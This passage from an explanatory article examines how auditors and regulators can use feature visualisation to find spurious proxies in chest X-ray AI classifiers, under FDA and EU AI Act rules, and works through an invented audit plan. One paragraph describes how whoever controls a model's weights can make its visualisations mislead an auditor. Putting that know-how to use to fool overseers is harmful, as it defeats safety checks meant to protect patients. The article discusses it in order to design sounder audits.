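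Many devices reach the US market through a 510(k) submission, in which the developer argues that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA allows a developer to compare an AI device with one that has no AI if the intended use is the same and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. A classifier that detects a collapsed lung only after a doctor has treated it would arguably raise such a question. The evidence would be its error rate on untreated patients, and an optimised image could do no more than prompt someone to measure it.

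The FDA's final guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) concerns plans that describe future changes to an AI device. If the FDA authorises such a plan, the developer can make the changes it covers without a new application. A plan that allows retraining should also require the developer to repeat the tests for known proxies, because an audit of one version is weak evidence about the next.

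### The dispute over audit use

According to Geirhos and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues proposed in 2019 to integrate feature visualisation "into the testbeds for AI applications". Their experiment with swapped colour channels is a good argument for this. But they had trained the classifier and knew what to look for, so the example shows how a developer can find a bug but doesn't show how an outsider can certify a product.

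Tagade and Rumbelow go further, claiming that their prototypes reveal spurious correlations and biases that quantitative methods cannot identify from test sets, and that the method avoids time-consuming inspection of the training data. Yet they checked their reading of the academic-gown prototype against new photographs and the training images. This supports their more modest position that visualisation complements test metrics.

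Geirhos and colleagues also consider feature visualisation a useful tool for studying networks. They object to its reliability, and their standard is demanding. They call a method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualisation without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data. They also prove that any guarantee requires prior knowledge of the network. A developer may have some of this knowledge, but an outside auditor usually has very little.

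These positions are compatible if visualisation is used only to find leads. A mistaken lead wastes some of the auditor's time, and a test on real X-rays will usually expose the mistake. The dispute becomes serious when an image is offered as evidence that a classifier is safe, because no later test then corrects an error.

The possibility of deliberate deception makes that use even harder to defend. Geirhos and colleagues showed that whoever controls a model's weights can make its visualisations misleading while barely changing its accuracy. They do not know whether a company would ever do this to get past a regulator, but a regulator doesn't need to estimate the probability if no approval depends on the images. Tagade and Rumbelow's reply does not remove this problem, because their experiments used networks that nobody had altered to mislead an auditor.

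### Who runs the audit, and with what access

The developer is best able to search for proxies because it has the weights, the training data and the means to retrain the model. It also has a commercial interest in finding none. An independent auditor doesn't share that interest but often has much less access.

| Access | What an auditor can do | What the auditor still cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses only | Test real and edited X-rays, and count how many diagnoses change | Measure changes too small to alter a diagnosis |
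| Probabilities | Also measure changes in the margin, and use search methods that need only outputs | Compute gradients or inspect activations |
| Weights, architecture and preprocessing | Also run feature visualisation and, with suitable X-rays, check path similarity | Trace a proxy to the training data, or train clean copies for comparison |
| Training data and code | Also count how often a proxy accompanies the disease, and plant known faults in copies | Detect data or earlier versions that the developer has not disclosed |

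Probabilities are more useful than they may seem. For a two-class model, an auditor can recover the margin m from the probability p of pneumothorax:

m = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The calculation fails if the product rounds its probabilities to 0 or 1, and it no longer gives the original margin if the product rescales them.

The AI Act makes full access to a model a last resort. Under Article 43(3), points 4.3 to 4.5 of Annex VII will apply to medical devices. A notified body examines the documentation and, where necessary, the training, validation and test data. It can ask the developer for further tests, and it must run its own if the developer's tests don't satisfy it. It can obtain the trained model and its parameters only if it gives reasons and other reasonable means have proved insufficient. So in a typical assessment, the notified body will be able to test the classifier's behaviour but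 not run feature visualisation.

The developer itself may lack access if it buys the network from another company. The 2026 amendment requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the developer needs to comply with the Act. If the developer intends to use feature visualisation, the agreement should specify access to gradients or weights. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from this requirement unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

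A sensible approach is therefore to divide the work between the developer and an independent auditor. The developer runs feature visualisation while it can still change the model, and keeps every image. If the auditor has access to the weights, it repeats the search with settings and random starting images that the developer did not choose. This makes selective reporting harder but doesn't guarantee that the images represent the model accurately. The auditor then tests the finished product on X-rays that the developer has never seen.

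Those tests of behaviour should decide the outcome, partly because they measure the performance being approved. A classifier that misses 28% of untreated patients does so regardless of what its optimised images look like. The tests also have a known margin of error, while nobody has measured how often radiologists find proxies in optimised X-rays. And a developer can't easily fake good results on X-rays it hasn't seen, provided that the auditor selects patients who represent the intended use and includes the combinations that expose a proxy.

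The auditor must also check that the visualised model is the one used in the product on sale. One way is to run the same 200 X-rays, with the same preprocessing, through the supplied weights and through the product, then compare the output probabilities. If they differ by more than rounding and small numerical differences would explain, the visualisations may describe a different model.

### A report that another auditor can repeat

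A second auditor should be able to repeat the work using only the report and the model. The report therefore needs a lot of detail, since even the choice of augmentations can determine whether a corner marker appears in a visualisation.

| Item | What the report should contain |
|---|---|
| Model version | The version number and a hash, a short code calculated from the weights file that changes if the file does |
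| Preprocessing | The image size, the conversion from the X-ray file to pixel values, and any normalisation |
| Target | The exact output, such as the margin, and whether the search raised or lowered it |
| Prior | The parameterisation, every penalty and its strength, and the source of any image statistics |
| Augmentations | The type, range and order of the random changes, including runs with some of them switched off |
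| Search | The optimiser, step size, number of steps, software versions and random seeds |
| Images | Every result, including noise and failed runs, with its final margin and path similarity |
| Readers | Each reader's background, what they knew beforehand, and their original descriptions |
| Predictions | The wording, sample size and threshold, with a date before the test |
| Test results | The counts, the intervals and the control edits, including tests that found no effect |

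Preprocessing is easy to overlook. Many networks expect normalised pixels, (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the training images. For ImageNet models, Tagade and Rumbelow apply the normalisation that the model expects. If μ is 0.5 and σ is 0.25, and an auditor forgets this step, an input of 0 corresponds to a pixel value of 0.5 and an input of 1 to 0.75. The network would then process every optimised image as if it contained nothing darker than mid-grey or brighter than 0.75. Another auditor who included the step could get quite different pictures and would not know why.

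The report should include all the images because a selection can support almost any conclusion. If 3 of 40 images contain a tube, printing only those 3 makes it look certain that the model uses the tube as a proxy, while omitting them hides the evidence that it might. Smaller companies can submit the Act's technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. They should still keep the full audit record, since nobody could repeat the search from a summary.

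Even with identical seeds, the second auditor may not obtain identical pixels, because processors differ slightly in how they round numbers and these differences grow over hundreds of steps. The comparison should therefore use results such as the final margins and the share of images in which readers describe a certain shape. If one team's readers find a tube in 14 of 40 images and another's find it in 11 of 40, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the second team's readers find it in only 2 of 40, one of the teams has probably made an error or left something out of its report.

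### A worked example

Suppose a developer seeks approval for a classifier that selects adult chest X-rays for urgent reading in emergency departments. An independent auditor writes the following plan before anyone generates a feature visualisation. All the numbers are invented.

1. *Test the documented proxies.* Drains, laterality markers and the view position have misled earlier classifiers, so the auditor tests them whatever the optimised images show.
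2. *Look for others.* The auditor makes 40 images for the pneumothorax margin, using four combinations of prior and augmentation and ten seeds for each. One combination has no shifts, rotation, rescaling or cropping. Another 40 images, made with the same settings from a classifier for bone fractures, are decoys.
3. *Define a lead.* Three readers describe the images without knowing the class. A shape becomes a lead if at least two of them describe it in 8 or more of the 40 pneumothorax images, and at least three times as often as in the decoys.
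4. *Test each lead.* The auditor adds the suspected object to 400 X-rays without a pneumothorax, and a smudge of similar size and brightness to copies of the same X-rays. The lead counts as confirmed if the object raises the share classified as pneumothorax by at least 5 percentage points more than the smudge does, with the whole 95% interval above 5.
5. *Measure performance where it matters most.* The classifier has to detect a pneumothorax in 250 real patients who have no drain. The lower end of the 95% interval for its detection rate must be at least 80%.

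Two readers describe "a small bright disc on a thin line" in 14 of the 40 images and 3 of the 40 decoys, so the shape meets the rule for a lead. A radiologist who knows the class suggests it is an electrode from a heart monitor. This is plausible because hospitals tend to monitor seriously ill patients. The auditor writes down the prediction and runs the paired test in step 4. The table gives a possible result for each outcome and the rule the auditor set beforehand.

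| Outcome | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy confirmed | The electrode changes 52 X-rays to pneumothorax and 8 the other way, a net change of +11 points (7 to 15) | The developer records the proxy as a known risk. It then either retrains the model and repeats the whole plan, or shows that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Suspicion refuted | 11 change to pneumothorax and 7 the other way, +1 point (−1 to +3) | The auditor clears this kind of electrode for this model version and population, provided that radiologists recognise the added object |
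| Undecided | 34 change to pneumothorax and 8 the other way, +6.5 points (3 to 10) | The auditor draws no conclusion and repeats the test on a larger set of new X-rays |
| Nothing seen | No shape meets the rule for a lead, so there is no electrode test | The report states that the search found no lead. The developer gets no credit for this, and the other tests go ahead |

Resolving the undecided case could take many X-rays. If the true effect were 6.5 points and the X-rays changed at the same rates, the auditor would need about 1,700 of them for the interval to stay just above 5 points. The auditor should not lower the threshold to reduce that number.

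A classifier that uses the electrode as a proxy may still work well on untreated patients. Suppose the auditor confirms the proxy, but the classifier detects 222 of the 250 untreated pneumothoraces, or 89% (85% to 93%). It passes step 5, so the main remaining problem is false alarms in monitored patients. A hospital might tolerate these if a radiologist reads every flagged X-ray promptly, and the instructions could warn users about electrodes. The regulator could then reasonably approve the device if the documented proxies cause no worse problem.

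Now suppose the readers see nothing unusual in any of the 40 images, but the classifier detects only 180 of the 250 untreated patients, or 72% (66% to 78%), and so fails step 5. The auditor may not know whether the cause is a dependence on drains, poor image quality or the difficulty of the cases. The developer will need to find out before it can fix the model, but the decision does not have to wait, because a classifier meant to find untreated patients has missed more than a quarter of them.
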